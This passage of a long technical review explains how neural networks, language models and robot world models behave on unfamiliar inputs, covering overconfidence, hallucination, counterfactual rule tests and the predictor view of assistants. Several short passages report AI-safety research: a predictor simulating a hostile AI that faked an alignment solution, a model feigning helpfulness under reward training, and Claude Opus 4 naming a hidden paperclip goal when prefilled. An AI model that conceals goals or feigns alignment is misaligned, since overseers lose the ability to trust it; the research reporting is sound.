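The theorem includes the word "almost" because of ties. Two answers could have identical weights in the last region, though Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normal network. A ray could also run exactly along the boundary between two answers, but almost none do.

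Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides every score by the same constant. Dividing by 10 lowers the confidence at x = 20 to 73%, but at x = 200 it is still over 99.99%. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the problem. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which work like the motor model with the bumps. Each score in a radial basis function network is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so softmax divides the probability about equally among the answers.

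They also measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random-noise images before a classifier was 99.9% confident that it was looking at, say, a particular digit. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise usually raised the multiplier, in one case to about 3 × 10^15, but the confidence still eventually reached 99.9%.

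The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be moved along a ray indefinitely. Even so, when Hein and colleagues clipped the enlarged noise to valid pixel values, the ordinary networks gave over 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

### Drifting towards a constant guess

Most unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in ways other than scale, such as sketches given to a network that learned from photographs, or scans from a different hospital's machine. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as such inputs become less familiar, predictions often drift towards the best constant guess, which is the answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore the input. Under log loss, this is the overall frequency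 of each outcome in the training data. In the invented hospital, 170 of the 300 patients recovered, so the best constant guess is a 57% chance of recovery. A network trained on the hospital's body scans might well predict something near 57% for a badly blurred scan.

Kang and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unusual inputs, such as blurred faces, drawings of familiar objects and product reviews by new customers. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a separate small model could tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The more unfamiliar the test inputs were, the closer the main model's predictions were to the best constant guess. This held for log loss and two other loss functions.

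One proposed explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. By the last layers, the output depends mostly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input, and these produce roughly the best single answer to give for every input. Measurements inside several image networks fit this explanation, but the proofs cover only a simplified kind of network.

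The drift is a tendency with known exceptions. It does not occur with adversarial inputs, which are images deliberately altered to mislead the network, because the alterations make the signal stronger. Another exception arose without any intent to mislead. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant guess when the photographs were blurred, but predicted greater ages as more random specks were added. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven skin texture as wrinkles. If so, a learned feature determined how the network extrapolated.

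The two results can both be true of the same network. In any one region, a ReLU network's score is a slope times the distance along the ray, plus a constant. An unfamiliar input usually points in a direction where the slope is small, so the constant makes up most of the score at ordinary distances. But as the distance keeps growing, even a small slope eventually outweighs any constant. Hein and colleagues' figures show something similar for a digit classifier. Its average confidence was 99% on digits, 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on random noise, moving towards the roughly 10% that a constant guess gives each digit. Its average confidence was 100% on noise that they had adjusted to raise it.

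It is reasonable to expect the drift toward a constant guess when inputs are merely odd, while the theorem is a warning about extreme or deliberately chosen ones. In either case, confidence is not a reliable sign of competence. If 95% of a hospital's patients recovered, the best constant guess is a 95% chance of recovery, and if a network had fallen back on that guess, its predictions would appear very confident.

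Developers can use the drift by choosing the constant guess. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible response to an image: 1 for naming the object correctly, −4 for naming it wrongly and 0 for abstaining. With ten kinds of object, naming one at random earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant guess assigns abstaining the highest reward. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers, whose constant guess is a mixture of object names, almost never abstained.

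### Unfamiliar questions and fine-tuning

The ReLU theorem does not carry over directly to language models. Their input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a fixed set of numbers, so a user cannot multiply the input by ever larger factors. Most language models also normalise their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, by rescaling them to a standard size. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that confidence can approach 1 as the theorem describes only if one score's lead over the others grows without limit. Layer normalisation, the type that language models typically use, keeps that lead bounded. (Batch normalisation, which is common in image models, does not, because it takes its scale from the training data.) A bounded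 lead can still be large, and a lead of 10 is enough for over 99.99% confidence, so language models can be extremely confident about unfamiliar questions even though the theorem does not explain why.

The drift towards a constant is more relevant. The 2023 experiments included a small language model, and image networks with layer normalisation showed the same shrinking signal. But developers also fine-tune an assistant by training the base model further on example questions and responses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the default comes from the fine-tuning examples that ask about things the base model does not know.

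When a fine-tuning example contains a question whose answer the base model learned in pretraining, fine-tuning can strengthen the existing link between the question and the answer. If the base model never learned the answer, there is no such link, but fine-tuning can still lower the loss by teaching the model what sort of response usually goes with similar questions. The model later gives that sort of response to other unfamiliar questions.

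The experiments used Llama 2 7B, an openly available model from Meta. For trivia questions, Kang and colleagues sampled twelve answers from the base model and counted how many were wrong. The more wrong answers, the more unfamiliar the question. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model, which differed only in how the examples were labelled:

| Responses in the fine-tuning examples | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
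|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The true answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" responses, assigned at random | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar questions |

The third version is a control. Its training data contained "I don't know" just as often as the second's, so the difference between them must come from which questions had that label. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer was B for half of the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions and C for the other half. The model's predictions for new unfamiliar questions approached 50% B and 50% C, but it still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

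Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of example answers, produced the same kind of default. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. Models learned to guess on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also scored −3, but to abstain if it scored 0.

For longer texts, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the responses during training. Its scores can also be wrong for unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on responses written by GPT-3.5, which included many true statements that the reward model could not recognise as true. It learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. They trained another on responses from Llama 2 itself, which were mostly false when the subject was unfamiliar, and it learned to give such claims low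 scores. When models trained with these scores wrote biographies, 53% of the stated facts were true with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plot summaries, the figures were 54% and 80%.

This is good evidence that relabelling changes the default, because only the labels varied in the main comparisons. But the evidence comes from a small model fine-tuned for one task at a time, and Kang and colleagues say their account does not yet cover questions that are only partly familiar. Many questions about unseen actions are partly familiar, including the one about car auctions in Iceland. The method also needs known answers to identify the unfamiliar questions, and for unseen actions those answers are usually unknown.

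### Recombining known parts

A network may be able to predict a new combination if it has learned the parts separately and the parts work together as they did in training. For example, someone who can add and knows that base 9 carries at nine instead of ten can work out that 45 + 36 is 82 in base 9 without having seen that sum before.

Actions that work well separately don't always work well together. A model that knew only how bleach and ammonia each clean a floor might expect a mixture of the two to clean it very well, but mixing them releases a toxic gas. Without knowledge of the chemistry, the model could not predict this, however well it recombined what it knew. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports a related pattern in six leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All of them were far from perfect at answering open-ended "what if" questions, but they did consistently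 better in science and technology, where stable mechanisms often govern the consequences.

A network may also fail to learn the parts separately. If it has seen only a few combinations, it can memorise each one whole and still get a low training loss. This would explain why Gangloff and Hůla's model, with its more varied training, handled new combinations much better than Zhao and colleagues' model. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments with small networks on artificial data, variety in the training data was essential for answering questions unlike those in training.

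The training procedure also matters. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) compared two ways of training models to answer questions about what characters in stories think and want. After training, the researchers changed a word or two in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer flipped. Models trained to imitate example answers lost 17 and 14 points of accuracy in two comparisons, while those trained by reinforcement lost about 8 and 5. Most of the remaining errors in the reinforcement group were on stories that the change had made ambiguous, so these losses probably exaggerate the problem. Vashishtha and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they trained models by imitation on their programs with hidden numbers. The models learned a shallow routine for inferring the hidden number and stopped using it when the inference became harder.

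### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Researchers can test recombination by changing one rule of a task that a model does well. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) compares the answer under the changed rule to the outcome a patient would have had under a treatment they didn't receive, because training shows the model what happens under the usual rule but not under the new one. Unlike the patient's outcome, the correct answer under a changed rule can usually be calculated, so researchers can check the model's answer against it.

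The best-known early test of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), altered eleven tasks. It also asked the models a much easier question about each new rule, to check whether they failed only because they had misunderstood the rule. For base 9, the easier question asked for the next whole number after a given one. The table gives some results for GPT-4, then a leading model, when prompted to reason step by step.

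| Task | Altered rule | Accuracy, usual rule | Accuracy, altered rule | Easy check of the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Work out what a Python program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

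Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 could barely apply a starting position that it could describe perfectly. On addition, it did even worse in base 9 when it was not prompted to reason first, scoring 23% compared with 100% in base 10.

GPT-4 did arithmetic more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarely used. How common a base was therefore seemed to matter more than how close it was to 10, which suggests that GPT-4 was partly recalling answers and partly working them out. Adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, so it had much of the required ability but did not use it when given only the instruction.

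Wu and colleagues note that their altered rules were uncommon but may have appeared in the training text. A rule that no text described might have produced a larger drop. But some of the altered tasks may be harder, and people might also do worse on them if they had to hurry.

Later tests found the same fault in newer models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning. When the problems introduced rules that contradicted ordinary ones, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% in the smaller. One model was told to do subtraction and addition before multiplication and division, but used the normal order anyway. So although reinforcement learning had an advantage on the altered stories, it does not guarantee flexibility. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives numbers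 and operators new meanings and generates each problem on the spot, so models cannot have memorised the answers.

Stronger models now apply a single changed fact easily but still make mistakes when they have to use it in several steps of reasoning. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, gave models tables of football data in which some facts were false, such as a player's nationality or a country's capital. The models had to answer from the tables alone. The false facts did not lower GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy when it only had to look up one entry. They lowered it by 10 percentage points when it had to connect several tables, and by 19 when it also had to compare, count or put events in order. In their explanations, it and other models often cited the real-world fact instead of the one in the table. The 19-point drop amounts to 14 questions out of 74, and the prompt did not ask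 for step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy fell by only 5 points on the hardest questions.

A model can correctly work out a rule's consequences and still not act on them. One example comes from atomic chess, in which a capture also blows up the pieces around it. Co and Konuganti's *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions where the habits of ordinary chess conflict with the atomic rule. The models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary rules in the same positions. In the most common failure, the model applied the explosion rule correctly while examining a line of play, but this did not change the move it chose. The positions were deliberately difficult, so these figures are close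 to the worst case.

### Turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same 80 problems in popular programming languages and in very rare ones, such as Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models solved all of the problems in Python or JavaScript but only 0–11% in the rare languages. Including worked examples in the prompt did not close the gap.

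Sharma and Chopra then ran a study with a third researcher, Thorat, on agents that could write and run code. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), an article about the study, six agents had scored between 73% and 80% on ordinary software tasks, but their scores in four rare programming languages were about twelve times as spread out. The strongest agents, which *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Escape Unfamiliar Languages* (2026) identifies as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mostly wrote programs in a language they knew well and used those programs to generate the code in the rare language.

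The most striking success is on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of abstract games without instructions, so players must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which let it keep notes, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules in its own shorthand, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

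GPT-6 Astra could try actions and observe the results, so it soon saw the effects of actions that were missing from its training data. But a model predicting what would happen if Iceland auctioned the right to own a car has no way to test the policy before answering.

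## How language models interpret an unprecedented scenario

A base model asked about auctions of car permits in Iceland predicts text about them, and only indirectly what would happen in Iceland. It learned to continue documents, so a prompt serves as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. Suppose a user types "Reykjavik, 3 March. Iceland today held its first auction of permits to own a car". The continuation depends on where such a sentence usually appears, which might be a newspaper, but also a satirical website, a novel or an economics exam.

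### Working backwards from the text

Hubinger and colleagues call such a prompt an observation conditional, because it supplies an observation rather than a fact. An ideal predictor would infer which states of the world most likely produced the text, and then predict what else those states would produce. In one of their examples, the text reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model whose training data showed that he grew up in the Bay Area might give more weight to an earthquake, and would then continue the same prompt very differently.

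The weighing follows Bayes' rule, so a source counts for more if it is common and often produces such text. The invented figures below show how many documents in a huge collection might open by reporting each event.

| Event in the opening sentence | Real reports | Fiction, parody or speculation | Chance that the text is a real report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland raises its fuel tax | 98 | 2 | 98% |
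| Iceland auctions the right to own a car | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The Earth stops turning | almost 0 | 5 | almost 0% |

There are fewer real reports of unlikely events, but novelists and satirists can write about anything, so a text describing a sufficiently unprecedented action is most likely to be fiction. A good continuation of a satire has to be funny, and a good continuation of a thriller needs something to go wrong. Either might describe the action's effects realistically, but a model can predict both kinds of text well without working out what those effects would be.

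The same weighing also keeps continuations close to ordinary life where possible. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay that builds on the same idea, points out that a predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they achieve a goal. If the prompt calls for a lot of paperclips, the most likely continuation is that someone buys them from a shop.

Hubinger and colleagues tried two prompts on GPT-3.5, a leading model when they wrote in January 2023. The first was just a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model's continuation began with an expression of regret that no single solution exists. This is a reasonable prediction, since nobody had solved the problem and a paper with that title would probably discuss what a solution might involve. The second prompt added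 "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research group that works on alignment. This time the model generated an announcement of a full solution and an outline of what the report would cover.

The second continuation looks more helpful, but Hubinger and colleagues note that it was a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem. They could not tell whether it was also the model's best attempt at solving it. The version of GPT-3.5 they used had been through post-training, which makes both results harder to interpret.

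### A real future or an invented present

An unprecedented action can only happen after the training data end. Given a prompt dated 2040, a model might forecast Iceland in 2040, including its likely population and cars, or it might write what someone today would write under a made-up date. Every page in the training data dated after the cut-off (when developers stopped collecting text) was a forecast, a fiction or a mistake, which makes the second possibility more likely.

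Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models of the time mostly did the second. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the real present, even when they told it to write from a future date. When they asked it whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated when it was written.

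This evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. GPT-3.5 could judge the same article inauthentic when it was dated 2050 and authentic again when it was dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and one about midterm elections in years without any, so it was a poor judge of authenticity in general. They had planned to include a prompt with a future date that seemed to improve the model's answers, but removed it when further tests left them unsure the effect was real.

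A good predictor should still leave some room for documents from after its apparent cut-off, because training text comes from many years and developers sometimes update an old model with newer text. Models' estimates of that cut-off are also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cut-off dates that models give with the dates their developers publish. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, which was nine months too early, and Cohere's Command R+ gave a date a year and a half too early. One likely reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so the training data contains less text about the last months before a cut-off. A model that places its cut-off too early will treat some real events as future ones.

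### Strange conditions and strange explanations

When a condition is very unlikely, all its explanations are unlikely too, and a predictor has to choose among them. The less plausible the ordinary explanation is, the more weight the odd ones get. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this mainly because they hoped to use predictors to obtain advanced research on AI safety. Suppose the prompt implies that a complete solution to alignment appeared this year. Human researchers were very unlikely to produce one so quickly. It is also unlikely that a hostile AI had already taken control and published a fake solution to mislead its readers, but that might be the better explanation, in which case the model would predict what a hostile AI would write.

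The argument also applies to less dramatic questions. Suppose a prompt reports that Iceland's parliament banned all private cars overnight by a unanimous vote. Parliaments rarely do this, so the most likely explanation might be a fuel emergency or a coup. If it were a coup, the continuation would describe life after a coup, but the user wanted to know the effects of a ban. This error comes from confusing observing an action with imposing it, and it can get worse the more unusual the action is.

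In reply to their own argument, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model might explain the condition by a milder difference elsewhere in the world. An impressive piece of alignment research is less surprising in a world where the whole field is further ahead, and a ban on cars is less surprising after twenty years of campaigns and local trials. Such an explanation limits how strange the predicted world has to be. But whether the model favors it over the coup depends on which is more probable, and there is no general reason why the milder explanation should be. They also suggest removing from the training data whatever makes the condition implausible, although the model might then learn to predict the filtering.

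Another possible explanation is that the text is a prompt. People have published many prompts online, so if an opening is improbable enough, the most likely explanation may be that someone wrote it to see what a model would say. A pure predictor might then continue the user's prompt instead of answering it. Hubinger and colleagues expected developers to fix this for commercial reasons, since such a model would be almost useless.

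Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, proposed that for models that generalise poorly, every condition should concern an event after the training data end. He reasoned that such a model may rely too heavily on what it saw in training. If a prompt describes a past in which something prevented the Industrial Revolution, the model may still include aeroplanes in later years because they appear so often in its training data, producing a history that fits neither the condition nor the real world. A condition on a later event doesn't require the model to disregard anything in its data. Under this rule, one could ask about Icelandic car auctions in 2030 but not about what would have happened if they had begun in 1990.

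Jermyn also preferred mild conditions, such as a US ban on exporting AI chip designs, which would be consistent with past American trade policy. But his rule permits only questions about the future, and GPT-3.5 probably answered those by inventing a present. His restriction therefore avoids one weakness of such models but depends on an ability they may not have.

### Making the condition credible

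The simplest remedy for the fiction problem is to add more detail to the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a web page titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could easily be an April Fools' joke. They would add that the page did not go up on 1 April, was still there on other days, and had been covered by reliable newspapers and technical reviewers. Each detail raises the odds that an event is real in proportion to how much more often it appears with real events than with invented ones. In the table, the odds that the Icelandic auction is real are 1 to 4. If an entry in the official gazette is 20 times as common in documents about real laws, adding one raises the odds to 5 to 1, or 83%. However, a novelist can invent a gazette entry too, and a user who adds many details may get one wrong, which makes fiction more likely again if the details are then inconsistent.

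A second proposal is to train the model on text in order of date, so that it always predicts later documents from earlier ones. Questions about the near future would then resemble its training tasks. However, nearly all of these tasks would involve predicting only a very short time ahead. Developers could leave longer gaps between batches of text, but then the model would have few examples to learn from.

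Hubinger and colleagues also suggest labelling every training document with its date and web address. A user could then ask the model for a page from a trusted site, dated in the future. The model would still have to allow for the label being false, so they recommend that developers never include false labels in the training data.

Later experiments give some reason to doubt that a date label affects a model deeply, at least when the label comes late. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured which year models treat as current, both by asking them to state it and by examining their grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was". The first year for which "is" or "will" becomes more likely indicates the current year implied by the model's grammar. In 13 base models, the implied year was on average within about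 ten months of the end of the training data.

They then fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo2-1B, on examples that began by giving the year as 2023, and tested it with 351 other years in place of 2023. It stated the new year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the year as 2058, the model stated 2058 but stopped using the past tense at 2030. The best of the newer models, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the right year, and its tenses matched that year 53% of the time. Verb tense is a narrow test, and a model could fail it and still reason well about 2058. The study also did not test Hubinger and colleagues' proposal, which was to label the documents in the original training. But the result suggests that a date in a prompt can change the year a model gives as the present without changing which years it writes about as past.

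Prompts have a similarly shallow effect on other facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model. On simple questions, only 9% of its responses used the false fact without citing the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and terms such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often when the prompt contained a false fact. They cite a 2025 comparison by Slocum and colleagues, in which models thoroughly adopted a false fact only after fine-tuning on many documents written as if it were true.

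Fine-tuning is less useful for predicting the effects of an unseen action. Someone would have to write the thousands of documents needed to train a model on a hypothetical Iceland with car auctions. Realistic documents would mention how the auctions had turned out, so the writer would have to guess the results, and the model would then repeat those guesses.

### Whether assistants still predict documents

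Most people use assistants, which post-training has taught to treat "what would happen if" as a request for analysis. They therefore seldom answer a question about Iceland with a satire, and the problem of models responding with fiction is much smaller in everyday use. Researchers disagree, however, about what kind of system post-training produces.

One possibility is that an assistant is still a predictor, with a condition built in. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward stage of post-training. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Korbak and colleagues proved that with such a penalty, the ideal result of training has the form of Bayes' rule:

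new probability of a response ∝ base model's probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model continues a question with a story or more forum chatter 90% of the time and with a direct answer 10% of the time, and suppose the reward is 0 for the former and 3 for a direct answer. Direct answers then rise to 69% if β is 1 and to 98% if β is 0.5. The reward serves as evidence that questions in the document get direct answers. On this view, the assistant's reply about car auctions is a prediction of what a helpful assistant would write.

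Hubinger and colleagues thought the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Training might instead turn the parts of the network that predict goal-directed people into a system that pursues goals of its own. Even if the hypothesis holds, "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't be used to tell which condition the model has adopted.

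*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, makes the fullest recent case for the predictor view. It argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of its evidence looks very much like backward inference. For instance, fine-tuning a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The old names are evidence about when the writer lived, and the model's other answers shift to match.

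Fiction can also influence an assistant's output. When someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about keeping its secret goal hidden, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. Its post-training probably never rewarded that answer, but paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI taking over the world. The test was contrived, because the model had to continue a sentence someone else had started, but it shows that the model can still fall back on the habit of continuing text that it learned before post-training.

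*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) provides evidence against a pure predictor view. It found that post-trained models are better at distinguishing text they are producing as the Assistant from text they are only reading. Their predictions also cover a much narrower range. Given an ambiguous prompt, a base model might continue with any of many topics, while a post-trained model tends to settle on one in advance. When the experimenters started its reply on a different topic, its next words became harder to predict. The narrower range alone is compatible with the predictor view, since predicting a very specific character would also produce a narrow range of text. It is harder to explain on that view why the models distinguish their own text from other text, because next-word training treats all text alike.

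The narrowing matters for anyone who asks how people might react to a new policy, because different people will react differently. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared one pair of small models, a base model and its post-trained version, on one writing task. The base model imitated the variety of real users slightly better, with a divergence from real behaviour of 0.557, against 0.609 for the post-trained version.

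Marks and colleagues do not insist that their account is complete. In a shorter summary, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic also doubts whether the account will still hold after longer and more intensive post-training. That seems the right concern, because the account rests on what models learn before post-training. For now, the predictor view explains much of what assistants do, especially when a prompt contains something odd, but it is no longer safe to assume it explains everything they do.

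### Real news mistaken for fiction

Events after the cut-off are a natural test because they are real but can seem as improbable to a model as invented ones. The clearest failures involve Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early, and according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, it insisted that the year was 2024 and responded to his news articles and screenshots by accusing him of a trick. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model was offline at first, and that it accepted the date and apologised once it was connected to the internet. Forgery was the best explanation for a newspaper from 2025 if the year was 2024, so the model's mistake was its assumption about the date.

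Other users saw the same pattern in Google's summaries of its reasoning. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer asked the model to help edit a factual newsletter about AI, and the reasoning summary described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because of the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a user's question from February 2026 about who led the US Department of War. The search results mentioned a second Trump term, and the reasoning summary included the line "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." The model still named the right person. In that user's experience, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer while treating the real world as a hypothetical.

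These cases fit the predictor account closely, including the choice between satire, fiction and a test. But they are anecdotes about one model, and post-training could have produced the same behaviour. Developers test models on many made-up scenarios, and one reader of the February post suggested that Google had trained the model to distrust instructions planted in web pages.

A similar-looking failure probably had a simpler cause. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT replied that it had not happened, and Perplexity, an AI search service, attributed the claim to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's model handled the same question properly. When journalism researchers repeated the question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and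 answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concludes that ChatGPT had probably failed to start a search the first time. If so, it had no news of the capture to mistake for fiction.

Assistants handle less startling changes well when they search. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' cut-offs, such as footballers' clubs and company results. With search, seven model configurations gave the current answer to 86–95% of direct questions. Many of the remaining errors were outdated answers. In two of the three models examined internally, the new club ranked above the old one partway through the calculation but fell below it in the last layers. This looks more like reverting to a familiar answer than judging the source to be fictional.

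An openly hypothetical question avoids most of this trouble. Someone who asks what would happen if Iceland auctioned car permits wants the assistant to treat the premise as coming from the prompt, as Qwen3-8B did with its false facts, and to reason from it anyway. The risk is greater when the auction has taken place and the user mentions it in passing. Pasting the announcement into the prompt then helps. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when Walters and colleagues made it look for the relevant page among search results, but none when they put the same page directly in the prompt.

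## Models that simulate physical actions, and choosing actions with them

A robot's world model takes the action as a separate input, usually a list of numbers for the motors, so there is no ambiguity about whether the action came from a news report or a novel. But the model can still ignore this input and predict the same future for every action.

### How a model can learn to ignore the action

Suppose an operator records many demonstrations of a robot picking up a cup. Whenever the open gripper is around the cup, the operator closes the gripper and the cup rises. A model trained on these records could learn that the cup rises if the gripper closes, or that it rises whenever the gripper is around it. Both rules fit every record, but they give different predictions for what happens if the gripper stays open around the cup.

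Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the general case. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the operator takes action a in situation s, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that situation s′ follows. What usually follows s in the records is then an average over the operator's habits:

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a

If the operator always takes the same action in s, only one term of the sum is above zero, so what usually happens is the same as what happens after that action. A model that learns the left-hand side then gets the lowest possible loss, even though its prediction does not depend on the action.

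Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result in *World Models Dream of Success*, starting from any model that uses the action. If each situation in the data comes with a single action, one can replace the model's action input with the action the operator would have taken in that situation. The new model depends only on the situation and has the same training loss. The data therefore allow a model that ignores the action, but Xu and colleagues note that a trained network may still learn an action's effect from related situations.

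A few exceptions in the records do little to train a model to use the action. Suppose the operator left the gripper open in 2 cases out of 100, and the cup stayed on the table. A model that always gives the cup a 98% chance of rising has an average log loss of 0.098 across the 100 cases. Using the action could reduce that loss to zero, but the gain is small and applies to only a few frames of each video.

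Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, check for this problem with an action-shuffle test. They measure a model's prediction error on a batch of recorded clips, then swap the actions at random between the clips and measure it again. If the predictions depend on the actions, the wrong actions should raise the error. Hansen and Wang divide the second error by the first and treat a ratio below 1.1 as a sign that the model ignores actions. An increase from 0.050 to 0.100 gives a ratio of 2, while an increase from 0.050 to 0.052 gives a ratio of 1.04.

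The test needs no new recordings, but passing it is weak evidence of competence. A high ratio shows that the predictions change with the action, but they may change in the wrong way.

Nam and colleagues used a related measure. They kept the situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of a set of alternatives, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The prediction changed less in situations where the demonstrators' goal left them little choice of action. In the Push-T task, for example, an agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target, and experts far from the block nearly always head towards it.

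### New combinations of familiar movements

Nam and colleagues built eight new tasks from four familiar ones. The positions and actions in the new tasks all appear in the training data, but many combinations of them are rare or missing. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to avoid the block that it pushes in Push-T. This requires only ordinary movement around a flat surface, but a model trained on Push-T did badly.

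Part of the problem was visual, because a new combination of positions also produces a new image. To separate this from other causes, Nam and colleagues tested predictors that receive exact positions instead of images. Planning with these predictors worked at least as well as on the original tasks when the new tasks involved free movement. It worked worse when they required pushing or gripping, and the prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large.

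They explain the difference by what each part of the prediction depends on. When an arm moves through empty air, its next position depends only on its current position and the command. The records contain plenty of such pairs, so it doesn't matter that the block has never been in that corner. When the arm presses on the block, the block's movement depends on the combination of contact point, angle and force, and the records may not contain that combination.

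### Predicted successes where the robot fails

Developers of robot datasets usually leave out failed attempts, so most recordings show the robot succeeding. A model that has learned only from such recordings will show success even when the robot's commands should make it fail. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this optimism bias. They took commands that complete a task and altered them in six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. They tested 12 model configurations, some taking motor commands and others written instructions. To check whether each video showed the expected failure, they used automatic judges, which agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time.

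| Model in Yang and colleagues' test | Normal tasks shown as completed | Failures shown as failures |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 49% |
| The same, after extra training on one robot | 92% | 23% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 13% |
| The same, after extra training on one robot | 92% | 13% |
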